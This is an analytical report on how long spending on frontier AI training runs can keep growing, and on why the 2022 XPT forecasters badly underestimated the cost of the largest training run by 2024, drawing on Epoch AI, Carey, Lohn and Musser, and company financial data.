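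### Whether anyone has asked about future training costs

No large survey of machine-learning researchers appears to have asked how long training costs can keep growing. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, all five questions about inputs concern the previous decade. The CSET question about the next decade covers the importance of compute but not its price.

The closest evidence comes from a much smaller 2018 survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, with 164 complete responses from people at three AI conferences. In one of two questions about compute, respondents estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited compute. About half (51.2%) expected the pace to at least double. The rest expected a smaller gain, presumably because they thought ideas, data or people would soon become the limit.

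For the other question, the organisers showed a graph from OpenAI in which the compute used in leading training runs doubled every 3.5 months. Respondents gave the probability that this trend would continue for five and for ten years. In the combined forecast, the trend had a more than 75% chance of lasting ten years.

Taken literally, that forecast means compute would double every 3.5 months, growing almost 11-fold a year and about 21 billion-fold in ten years. If performance per dollar improved 1.49-fold a year, costs would still rise about 7.2-fold a year. If a training run cost $1 million in 2018, its successor in 2028 would cost about $390 trillion, several times the world's yearly economic output.

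Actual growth in compute has been much slower. Epoch AI found that growth among the largest models slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after roughly 2018, around the time the respondents answered. Some may have meant only that compute would keep growing quickly. Others probably extended the line on the graph without calculating the cost, which the organisers had not asked them to do.

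## How long spending on training can keep growing

Training costs can keep multiplying every year only until the next training run would cost more than anyone could or would pay. Since 2018, several analysts have calculated how soon that will happen. Their arithmetic was similar, but their answers were very different, mostly because they disagreed about how fast costs were growing.

### The time left before the ceiling

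Suppose that a training run costs C dollars today and that the cost grows by the same factor, g, every year. After t years a run costs C × gᵗ. The trend is sustainable for as long as that amount stays at or below the spending ceiling. Setting the two amounts equal and taking logarithms gives the time left:

*time left = ln(ceiling ÷ current cost) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of cost)*

A run that costs $100 million could become 3,000 times as expensive before it reached $300 billion, about 1% of yearly US output. Ajeya Cotra uses the same share as the ceiling in a well-known model of AI timelines. The table gives the years left for this ceiling and for two others:

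| Yearly growth in cost | Ceiling of $30 billion | Ceiling of $300 billion | Ceiling of $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5-fold | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 4-fold | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| 2.4-fold | 6.5 | 9.1 | 11.8 |

Training costs would grow 11.5-fold a year if compute doubled every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI reported in 2018, and chips never became cheaper. Anthropic's total compute spending has recently grown about 4-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training runs grew 2.4-fold a year.

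Even at 2.4-fold annual growth, a ceiling ten times higher adds only 2.6 years. Errors in the growth rate matter more than whether a government would pay 1% or 10% of national output for one run. Within the 90% confidence interval for the 2.4-fold rate, the time to reach $300 billion ranges from 7.5 to 11.6 years.

The current cost and the ceiling also have to use the same measure. GPT-4's acquisition cost is twenty times its amortised cost, so if spending grows 2.4-fold a year, mixing the two measures shifts the estimate of when spending reaches the ceiling by 3.4 years.

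Analysts who project spending from the growth of compute must also assume how fast its price will fall. Price-performance that doubles every two years delays the $300 billion training run by only about six months if compute grows 11.5-fold a year, but by almost two years if compute grows 4-fold a year. If the spending ceiling rises 5% a year with the economy, spending can keep growing 2.4-fold a year for about six more months.

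### OpenAI's doubling every 3.4 months

The graph shown to conference attendees in the 2018 survey came from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published that May. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model. Between the two, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. Better chips explained part of this growth, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

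OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years but didn't say when it would end. It estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, OpenAI concluded that "absolute limits remain far away".

The limits on spending were not very far away. Spending on hardware would have to grow 200,000-fold from $5 million to use up the world's hardware budget. If compute grows 11.5-fold a year, this takes five years at constant prices, and less than seven if computing becomes ten times cheaper every four years. OpenAI claimed only that growth could continue for a few more years, and its argument supported that.

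The premise that failed was the measured growth rate, which came from a period when training runs had started out very small. AlexNet's developers had trained it on two graphics cards in less than a week, and until 2014 most results came from training on eight chips or fewer. A laboratory can easily afford a thousandfold increase in a budget that small.

### Carey's 3.5 to 10 years

Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a short guest post for AI Impacts, used OpenAI's graph to forecast costs. A team in the 2022 XPT relied on this post.

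Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including experiments before the final run. This was a rough guess, since the final run alone would have cost $35 million at Google's public rental price. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months for compute and assumed that computing would become ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. He calculated from these figures that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

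Carey set two ceilings on training spending. For companies it was $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on R&D in a year, and the trend would reach it in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. For the US government it was $200 billion, or 1% of US output, which the trend would reach in 5 to 6 years. The Manhattan Project had cost nearly 1% of one year's output, spread over three years. Carey's full range extends to 10 years because it includes a case in which new kinds of hardware make compute 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the usual improvement. Without such a breakthrough, his assumptions imply that the trend ends by 2024.

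Carey's footnotes contain an algebra error. If compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years and prices fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, not every 1.13 to 1.39 years as his formula gives. The correction shortens the estimate for the government to between 4.5 and 5.5 years and the estimate for the companies to between 3.5 and 4.2 years. An error of a few months hardly affects an estimate this rough, and Carey presented his figures as upper bounds.

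The trend ended well before any run cost $20 billion. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* reports that the compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021. By 2021, a run on the old trendline would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

Carey's growth rate, like OpenAI's, therefore did not hold. His price assumption has held up. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in GPU performance per dollar, or tenfold in about nine years. His ceiling on company spending now looks too low. OpenAI, a small non-profit laboratory in 2018, planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Most of this does not go to any single training run, but a company with that budget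 could spend $20 billion on one.

### Lohn and Musser's collision with US output

At CSET, Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, kept the 3.4-month doubling time and asked when a training run would cost as much as the entire US economy produces in a year. They used the rental price of Google's chips and tried three assumptions about it:

| Compute per dollar | Cost of the largest run passes US output in |
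|---|---|
| Stays constant | June 2026 |
| Doubles every four years | November 2026 |
| Doubles every two years | May 2027 |

Nobody expected a run to cost that much, so Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. Had it continued, the largest run would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and as much as a year of the Apollo programme by October 2024. They put Apollo at 2.2% of US output a year. Carey's figures put NASA's whole budget at its 1966 peak at only about 0.55%, but with 11.5-fold annual growth, a four-fold error in a spending ceiling changes the date the trend reaches it by just seven months.

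The three dates are close together because compute grows so fast in the calculation that no plausible fall in prices can keep up. At the growth rates analysts have measured since, however, the price of compute can shift the dates by years.

The calculation also started from a hypothetical training run. On the trendline, the largest run at the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million, while GPT-3 had probably cost about $4.6 million in 2020. Lohn and Musser noted that GPT-3 was below the trendline, and that a trillion-parameter model Nvidia's researchers had outlined would have been a year behind it. They took both as signs that the slowdown might have begun, and they were right. The gap kept growing, and when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a run on the trendline would have used more than 80 times as much compute as GPT-4 did.

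Lohn and Musser also considered two physical limits. The first was the supply of chips. They estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and that by December 2025 a single training run on the trendline would have needed all 35 million for three years. The second was communication between chips. Developers have to split a large model across many chips, which then spend time waiting for one another's results. Lohn and Musser called this "arguably the main impediment" to larger models, and some experts doubted that developers could split the work much further.

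That ceiling turned out to be much too low. Megatron-Turing, one of the largest models of 2021, used 4,480 GPUs, and by 2025 the largest clusters had more than 100,000 much faster GPUs. Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that growth in compute would slow. But they expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and training runs have since grown much larger while methods have also improved.

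### Slower growth and a longer trend

Estimates from better data soon replaced the 3.4-month doubling time. InfoQ (2022) reported that researchers who later formed Epoch AI had compiled a dataset of 123 models, three times as many as earlier efforts. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before deep learning and about every 6 months after it took off. For a separate group of very large models, it doubled about every 10 months.

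These researchers' 2022 projection combined falling prices and rising budgets in a single growth trend for compute. It did not show what future runs would cost, so nobody can tell whether its price assumption or an implied spending ceiling was wrong. It had compute doubling every 10 months, or growing 2.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI now estimates 5-fold annual growth for leading language models since 2020. The two figures cover different sets of models, but the 10-month doubling time was too slow for the models that now cost the most. The earlier 3.4-month figure was far too fast.

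Cottier and colleagues then measured costs directly. They found that amortised costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, based on 41 models that were each among the ten largest when released by their developers. Rental costs and the purchase cost of the hardware both grew 2.5-fold a year, so the growth rate hardly depends on the measure. Excluding Google's models, whose chips are not for sale and have no public price, has a larger effect, raising the growth in amortised costs to about 3-fold a year.

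In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, two years earlier than Cottier and colleagues' trend implied. The trend did better in the one case outsiders can check reasonably well. Extending it from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5's release in early 2025 gives an amortised cost of about $220 million, or perhaps $440 million at rental prices. Epoch AI's estimates of the chips, training time and rental prices for GPT-4.5 imply a median cost of about $390 million.

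If the amortised cost of the largest training run is $1 billion at the start of 2027 and grows 2.4-fold a year, it would reach the $300 billion ceiling in mid-2033. At the 3.5-fold rate that Epoch AI now gives for leading language models, it would do so two years earlier. The cost of buying the hardware would pass the ceiling sooner, at the end of 2029, if it is $20 billion for the 2027 run and grows 2.5-fold a year.

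### Company budgets in 2026

Developers have published almost nothing about the cost of their newest training runs, but more is now known about their total spending on compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

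The supply of computing power is growing more slowly than this. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the largest single data centre has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024. The capital spending that pays for most of this has grown about 70% a year.

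| Quantity | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute | about 4-fold |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | about 3-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7-fold |

A laboratory's spending on its largest training run can grow faster than its total spending on compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. If a laboratory raised the share of R&D compute used for its final training run from 10% to 50%, the run could be five times as large without a larger budget. At a growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, a fivefold increase takes almost two years.

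### The case for growth until 2030

*AI in 2030* extends existing trends and looks for reasons they might break. In its projection, training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year, and the largest models of 2030 use about 10²⁹ FLOP, around 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. Training costs grow 2- to 3-fold a year. The cluster for the largest run costs about $200 billion to buy, while the amortised cost of developing a model is in the billions.

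Epoch AI considers this the most likely outcome. For the years until about 2028, it cites companies' existing spending commitments, which matched the trend. For later years, it cites revenue at the leading laboratories, which had been growing 2- to 3-fold a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if that growth continued. Epoch AI names investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or electricity, and the automation of AI research as the most credible causes of a break in the trend, though automation could also speed growth up.

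Most of the growth in compute will have to come from larger clusters, because a training run that starts later, with better chips and methods, can overtake one that lasts too long.

### The case for a slowdown from lead times

Epoch AI has also published an argument that growth will slow much sooner. It concerns the lead time, from the moment a company plans a model to the moment it deploys it. A laboratory can rent a few hundred chips within days, but a much larger order may require a new data centre or even a new chip factory:

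| What the laboratory has to arrange | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

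On these estimates, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI expects investors to fund one increase and wait for the results before deciding on the next, because they don't know what a much larger model will earn. Longer lead times make each wait longer.

In mid-2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and Epoch AI estimated that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI moves the date to about 2035. A delay of one year per tenfold increase would by itself move the date by less than two years. The rest of the shift comes from Epoch AI letting the delays accumulate.

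The argument depends on investors waiting for results, but so far they have waited less than Epoch AI expected. OpenAI's compute spending roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A company that signs contracts years ahead can begin the next data centre before the last one has earned anything. Construction can also take less than the typical 1 to 2 years. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

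This doesn't refute the argument, because the longest lead times in the table apply to investments that laboratories are only now beginning to make. Epoch AI also applied the argument only to a laboratory's total compute, and thought training runs could keep growing 5-fold a year for another one or two years by taking a larger share of it. Ordering in advance weakens the link between lead times and slower growth, but it makes a wrong guess about demand much more expensive.

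### Chips

The leading laboratories have been able to grow faster than the chip supply because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together were using 15% to 20%. Even with xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta, the total was probably less than half. Much of the rest served Google's cloud customers, ran recommendation systems or belonged to smaller developers.

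A developer's share of the world's AI compute cannot exceed 100%. If OpenAI and Anthropic have 20% of that compute and quadruple it each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. For their compute to keep growing 4-fold a year, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or 3% of US output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

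In 2025, the largest training runs each used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while they were in progress. The compute used in such a run was growing 4- to 5-fold a year, while installed capacity was growing 2.3-fold. At those rates, one run would need every AI chip in the world after roughly five to seven years. Growth would have to slow before then, because serving customers also takes chips.

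Demand from customers may already be tightening supply. Emberson and Sevilla of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for the output of AI models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of the year, raising costs for laboratories that rent at short notice. Every forecast since Carey's had assumed that prices would fall or, at worst, stay constant. If compute grows 4-fold a year while its price rises 30%, costs grow 5.2-fold. A chip shortage can therefore cause spending to reach a ceiling sooner, even as it slows the growth of compute.

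### Electricity

The largest training runs used somewhat over 0.1 gigawatts of power in 2025. Epoch AI expects them to need about 10 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues, and only the largest power plants generate that much. Developers can spread a run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra, and can add power quickly with gas turbines, or with solar panels and batteries. *AI in 2030* leaves open whether anyone can organise a run of more than a few gigawatts by 2030.

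OpenAI's total capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. If it reaches that figure, it will have enough electricity under contract for a 10-gigawatt training run two or three years before runs would reach that size on the trend. However, this capacity is spread over many data centres and also has to serve customers.

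The cost may be harder to manage than the supply. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that price, ten gigawatts would cost $380 billion, which is more than 1% of US output and almost twice the $200 billion that *AI in 2030* gives for the largest cluster. Cheaper chips could narrow the gap by 2030. Otherwise, within about four years, the purchase cost would pass the ceiling that Carey and Cotra chose.

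### Capital

Few laboratories could pay for such a cluster from their own cash, but they may not need to. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. Five data-centre projects borrowed another $15.2 billion against future rent.

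The suppliers made most of this lending possible. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, agreed to cover lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Most of the supported chip debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without support pays 8.5%. The supported lenders also get their money back first, which explains part of the difference. By November, Broadcom was backing a $63 billion chip deal (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

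Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the main limit in the near term. This seems right for the next year or two, since investors were willing to lend even without Broadcom's support, though at a higher price. But Anthropic's commitments are now about eighteen times as large as the debt in that study, and lenders will begin to worry about a supplier that backs too many customers.

The large cloud companies are also running short of spare cash. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that they would spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI calculated in June that this spending would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow the difference for some time, but it can't grow every year unless lenders expect AI to pay for it.

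### Revenue

Lenders and suppliers are betting on what customers will eventually pay, and Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence on that bet. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, and it spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, nearly five times as much. This spending therefore fell from about 150% of revenue to 58% in a year, which suggests that revenue was becoming less of a constraint on spending.

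In the most recent quarter, however, compute rose as a share of revenue, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The company blamed this mainly on the high price of compute it had bought at short notice, and also on a charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Contractual discounts and lower prices for its models reduced its revenue by about $600 million. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter is still more than 4-fold a year, which would support the recent growth in compute spending, but not for long if the rate kept falling at that pace.

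If Anthropic's compute bill grew 4-fold a year, it would rise from $40 billion a year to $300 billion in about a year and a half, and OpenAI's would reach $300 billion at nearly the same time. If compute stayed at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would then need sales of more than $500 billion a year, over seven times its current rate. Epoch AI expects growth to slow as the laboratories approach the size of the world's largest companies, from 3-fold a year to 2-fold, then to 50% and eventually to 20% or 30%. At 50% growth, Anthropic's compute bill would take about five years to reach $300 billion. Its largest training run could grow faster for a while, but only if Anthropic took chips away from experiments and paying customers.

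## The 2022 tournament forecast of the most expensive training run

In October 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) finished forecasting how much the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million. OpenAI had probably spent more than that on GPT-4 before the tournament closed, and in 2024 it trained a model that cost several times as much. The organisers published the teams' reasons along with their forecasts, so readers can see much of the thinking behind the mistake.

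### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups: experts in subjects related to existential risk, and superforecasters, who had built their record of accuracy on questions about the near future. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but another of the institute's posts reverses those numbers. The discrepancy matters little here because most of both groups skipped the question about training costs.

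Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to existential risk. They said that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes for the outcomes that matter are hard to find. The XPT rewarded good explanations as well as accuracy. Hadshar describes in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* a four-stage process that encouraged participants to write reasons that would improve other people's forecasts.

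Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put them into teams, which argued in writing and produced a joint summary, called a rationale, for each question. Participants could earn money for good performance and for staying until the end. They also predicted one another's forecasts, which let the organisers score them on questions that can't be settled for decades.

### The question and the answers

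For Question 46, forecasters predicted how much money would be "spent on compute in the largest AI experiment" by the end of each of the three years. Experiments with unreleased models counted. If no authoritative source gave the amount, a panel of experts would decide it.

For each date, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and the analysts took each group's median for each percentile. The superforecasters' results were:

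| By the end of | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $35 million | $70 million |
| 2030 | $100 million | $250 million |
| 2050 | about $300 million | about $1 billion |

Their 5th percentile was $10 million for 2024 and about $50 million for 2050.

The amounts for 2050 follow from growth rates. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling time of 8.4 years. At that rate, spending doubles 3.1 times in 26 years, growing from $35 million in 2024 to $300 million in 2050. Hadshar also gives yearly growth of 6.4% for the 5th percentile and 11% for the 95th, which produce the other two 2050 amounts. The amounts for 2030 come from a reader's correction in the comments on Hadshar's personal assessment, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*.

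Calculating the later forecasts from the 8.4-year doubling time gives numbers that are much too low. Applied to the 2024 median, it gives $57 million for 2030 instead of $100 million. The superforecasters expected costs to grow about 19% a year until 2030 and less than 6% a year after that, so the single doubling time describes neither period.

All of these rates are far below the historical rate. At the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues measured, costs would rise from $35 million to $300 million in two and a half years, whereas the superforecasters expected this rise to take 26 years.

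The experts' median for 2024 was higher, at $60 million. Their growth rates to 2050 ranged from 5.7% a year at the 5th percentile to 19.5% at the 95th, so even the highest was much slower than recent growth.

### Who answered

Hadshar analysed question 46 together with two others. Between 31 and 32 superforecasters and between 14 and 21 experts answered each question, so at most 53 of the 169 participants forecast training costs. Only five or six of the experts who answered each question were AI specialists, and about a third worked on other subjects, such as biosecurity, nuclear weapons or climate change.

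With five specialists, the median is the third-highest answer, so one person changing their answer can move it a lot. Hadshar considered the group too small to analyse and pooled the experts from all fields. The $60 million is therefore an estimate by experts in general rather than by people who train AI models, and the $35 million is even further from an estimate by people who train them.

The experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. Even the experts' first forecasts now look too low, so discussion made the experts less accurate. One reader of the results thought the superforecasters seemed to defer to one another a lot and suspected groupthink. The experts may simply have been convinced by the arguments for low costs, several of which were reasonable.

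### The reasons for low and high forecasts

According to one team's rationale, members with low forecasts started from the cost of current projects and applied "a modest multiplier", while members with high forecasts followed Ajeya Cotra. In 2020, Cotra had predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025 and a $100 billion run by 2040.

Cotra had based her estimate on what a company could afford. Several of the largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and had market values about ten times as high. She thought a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project that could transform the economy. She then allowed for the whole project costing 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final training run. For the long term, she capped the cost of one run at 1% of the largest country's output, with the Manhattan and Apollo projects in mind.

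Multiplying current costs forecasts what companies will spend if little changes. Cotra's method estimates what they could spend if they had a strong enough reason, and she assumed they would have one. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar calls that assumption an upper bound rather than a median estimate, which seems fair. But the low forecasters, for their part, assumed that nothing would give companies a reason to spend much more.

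Judging by the rationales, most of the low forecasts started from about $10 million. One team wrote that training costs had been stuck near that amount for several years, and put AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 game-playing program, in the same range as PaLM, Google's 2022 language model. Participants gave several reasons why costs would stay low.

One reason was a shortage of data. DeepMind's 2022 results from a language model called Chinchilla suggested that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text. One team concluded that there would not be enough data to train models with more than about 100 billion parameters, so developers would build smaller models and use less compute. The team did not expect GPT-4 to be much larger than Chinchilla.

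But training compute depends on both the amount of data and the number of parameters, so a smaller model trained on more text can need just as much. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, by Epoch AI's estimates. One participant had doubted that a shortage of text would hold developers back for long, since they could turn to other data, such as video.

The economic downturn was another reason. Share prices had fallen, Meta and Google were cutting costs, and one team wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over. Cotra also cited the downturn in becoming slightly less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025. Yet a run costing $35 million, or even $350 million, was small for companies with tens of billions of dollars in cash. A company can cut its total costs and still spend ten times as much on one project if it thinks that project is its best chance of growth.

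Several teams expected cheaper chips, better algorithms and the reuse of existing models to offset the growing size of new ones. One predicted that costs would plateau after 2030 and perhaps fall. These improvements make a given model cheaper to train, but they reduce spending only if developers are content with the same model. A team that expected fierce competition between rich companies had good reason to doubt that they would be.

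One team noted general agreement that training runs of more than a few months were unwise, which might limit their cost. This limit has turned out to matter less than the team thought, because developers can add chips instead, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. The team also suggested that developers might build AI from many separately trained parts, so that total spending could rise sharply while each experiment stayed small. Finally, it wondered whether companies had recently increased their spending for the sake of status, and would soon stop paying for it.

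The arguments for higher forecasts were shorter. Participants mentioned competition between wealthy companies, the value that AI products would create, rivalry between the United States and China, and an international project like the Large Hadron Collider. A few imagined AI speeding up the economy so much that almost any amount would be affordable. The first two arguments describe what happened fairly well. These arguments as a whole had little effect on the result, because a few very high forecasts barely move a group's median.

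### From a spending limit to a low forecast

One team cited the note that Carey had written for AI Impacts in 2018. This is a documented case of a published argument about how long costs can grow entering a panel's forecast. Slightly expanded, the team's reasoning was:

1. In 2018, the cost of the largest training run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
2. At that rate, a run would cost $200 billion five or six years later, in 2023 or 2024.
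3. That is more than the total budget of even the biggest companies.
4. The trend therefore cannot continue past 2023 or 2024.

The argument is sound up to this point, but it rules out only one growth rate and barely narrows down the cost of the largest run in 2024. If the trend had continued until companies could no longer pay, that run would have cost billions of dollars. A forecast of $35 million needs a further reason to think that costs would stop growing long before they reached the limit of what companies could pay.

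The team wrote that training costs seemed to have flattened out and would be similar in 2024, and pointed out that GPT-3's cost was far below the old trendline.

But the flattening weakens the argument from the spending limit. If the largest run in 2022 cost only about $10 million, the $20 billion that Carey thought a company could afford was 2,000 times as much. Carey's date for the end of the trend assumed that costs had been multiplying since 2018, and if they had not, the limit was still years away.

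If costs had started growing again from $10 million in October 2022 at the full speed of the old trend, the largest run would have cost between $355 million and $940 million at the end of 2024. Costs would not have reached $20 billion until the middle of 2026 at the earliest, or until 2031 at 2.4-fold annual growth. The note therefore gave no reason to expect the largest run in 2024 to cost less than a few hundred million dollars.

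The low forecast depended on the flattening, and the note made the forecast look better supported than it was. Nobody had run out of money at $10 million, so the pause must have had some other cause, which could disappear. But a participant who saw that the trend had stopped and believed that it had to stop could easily conclude that costs had reached their natural level.

The note's effect on the forecasts is unknown. Hadshar quotes eight teams on this forecasting question, and only one mentions the note. At least two others wrote that costs had stalled or that growth might be slowing, without citing any limit on spending, so the group's median might have been just as low without Carey's note.

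### What the largest runs have cost since

GPT-4.5 is the best candidate for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024. OpenAI released the model in early 2025, but Epoch AI thinks the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips using satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. At rental prices, its inputs imply a median cost of about $390 million, with a 10th percentile of about $205 million.

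On that measure, the superforecasters' median was 11 times too low and the experts' was 6.5 times too low. The superforecasters' 95th percentile, $70 million, was a third of the low estimate for GPT-4.5. Even if the amortised cost was half of the rental cost, as it is on average, the run would still have cost about $195 million, far outside the range.

An even more expensive run may have remained secret. If Anthropic's Dario Amodei was right that developers were likely to spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024, the superforecasters' forecast was nearly 30 times too low.

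The forecasts for later years have already proved too low as well. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the amortised cost of the most expensive run to date, using Epoch AI's database. That cost grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. If GPT-4 cost $40 million, the record is now about $400 million, which exceeds the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2030 and their median for 2050.

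The most expensive training run may also have exceeded their 95th percentile for 2050. Renting enough chips to train Grok 4, the largest known run, would cost $1.1 billion at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Both inputs are guesses, and reasonable changes to them could halve the figure or more than double it.

### A wrong starting point

For 2024, the superforecasters were wrong mainly about the present. If they started from $10 million, as the rationales suggest, their median allowed costs to grow 3.5-fold by the end of 2024. The most expensive run of 2022 was in fact GPT-4, at an amortised cost of $40 million, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was about 4.9-fold:

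| Source of the error | Amortised cost | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point too low by a factor of | 4 | 8 |
| Growth until 2024 too low by a factor of | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Forecast too low by a factor of | 5.6 | 11 |

The table assumes that renting cost twice the amortised cost for both models. Not every participant started from $10 million, so this split of the error is rough, but on either measure the starting point accounts for at least four-fifths of the error on a logarithmic scale. Someone who knew the right cost for GPT-4 and expected the same short-term growth as the superforecasters would have forecast $140 million at amortised cost or $280 million at rental prices. Both are within about 30% of the estimates for GPT-4.5.

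Bad data also affected the neighbouring question, on the price of computing. One team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures, mostly from an outdated Wikipedia article, and had predicted future prices worse than existing chips had already achieved. The rationales for question 46 contain no similar admission, but they show participants comparing a handful of published models before the most expensive run of the time was public.

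For the later dates, the growth rate matters much more than the starting point. The superforecasters' median rises less than threefold between 2024 and 2030, while costs that grow 2.4-fold a year rise about 190-fold over those six years. Correcting the starting point would have raised their 2030 median to only $1.1 billion at rental prices. A missing number does not explain the participants' error about growth, because they had seen costs rise very quickly before 2018 and chose to treat the pause that followed as permanent.

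The superforecasters were also far too confident. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was seven times their 5th. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5, made after the run was over, have a comparable range of about fivefold. Forecasters looking more than two years ahead should have been much less certain than analysts looking back. For 2050, nearly three decades away, the 5th and 95th percentiles implied growth of between 6.4% and 11% a year, both far below the growth of the previous decade.

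### What the wording can explain

The phrase "spent on compute" leaves open which measure of cost to use, and the choice greatly changes the answer for the end of 2024:

| What a forecaster might count | Estimated cost | Multiple of the $35 million median |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, amortised | $40 million | 1.1 |
| GPT-4, at rental prices | about $80 million | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.5, amortised | about $195 million | 5.6 |
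| GPT-4.5, at rental prices | $390 million | 11 |
| GPT-4, purchase of the hardware | $800 million | 23 |

The question included unreleased models, so GPT-4.5 counts, and the superforecasters' median was wrong by every measure of that model's cost. The median looks accurate only against the top row. A participant who ignored unreleased models and counted amortised costs might have expected an answer near that figure. GPT-4 was still the most expensive announced model at the end of 2023, when Cottier and colleagues' data end, with Gemini Ultra next at $30 million.

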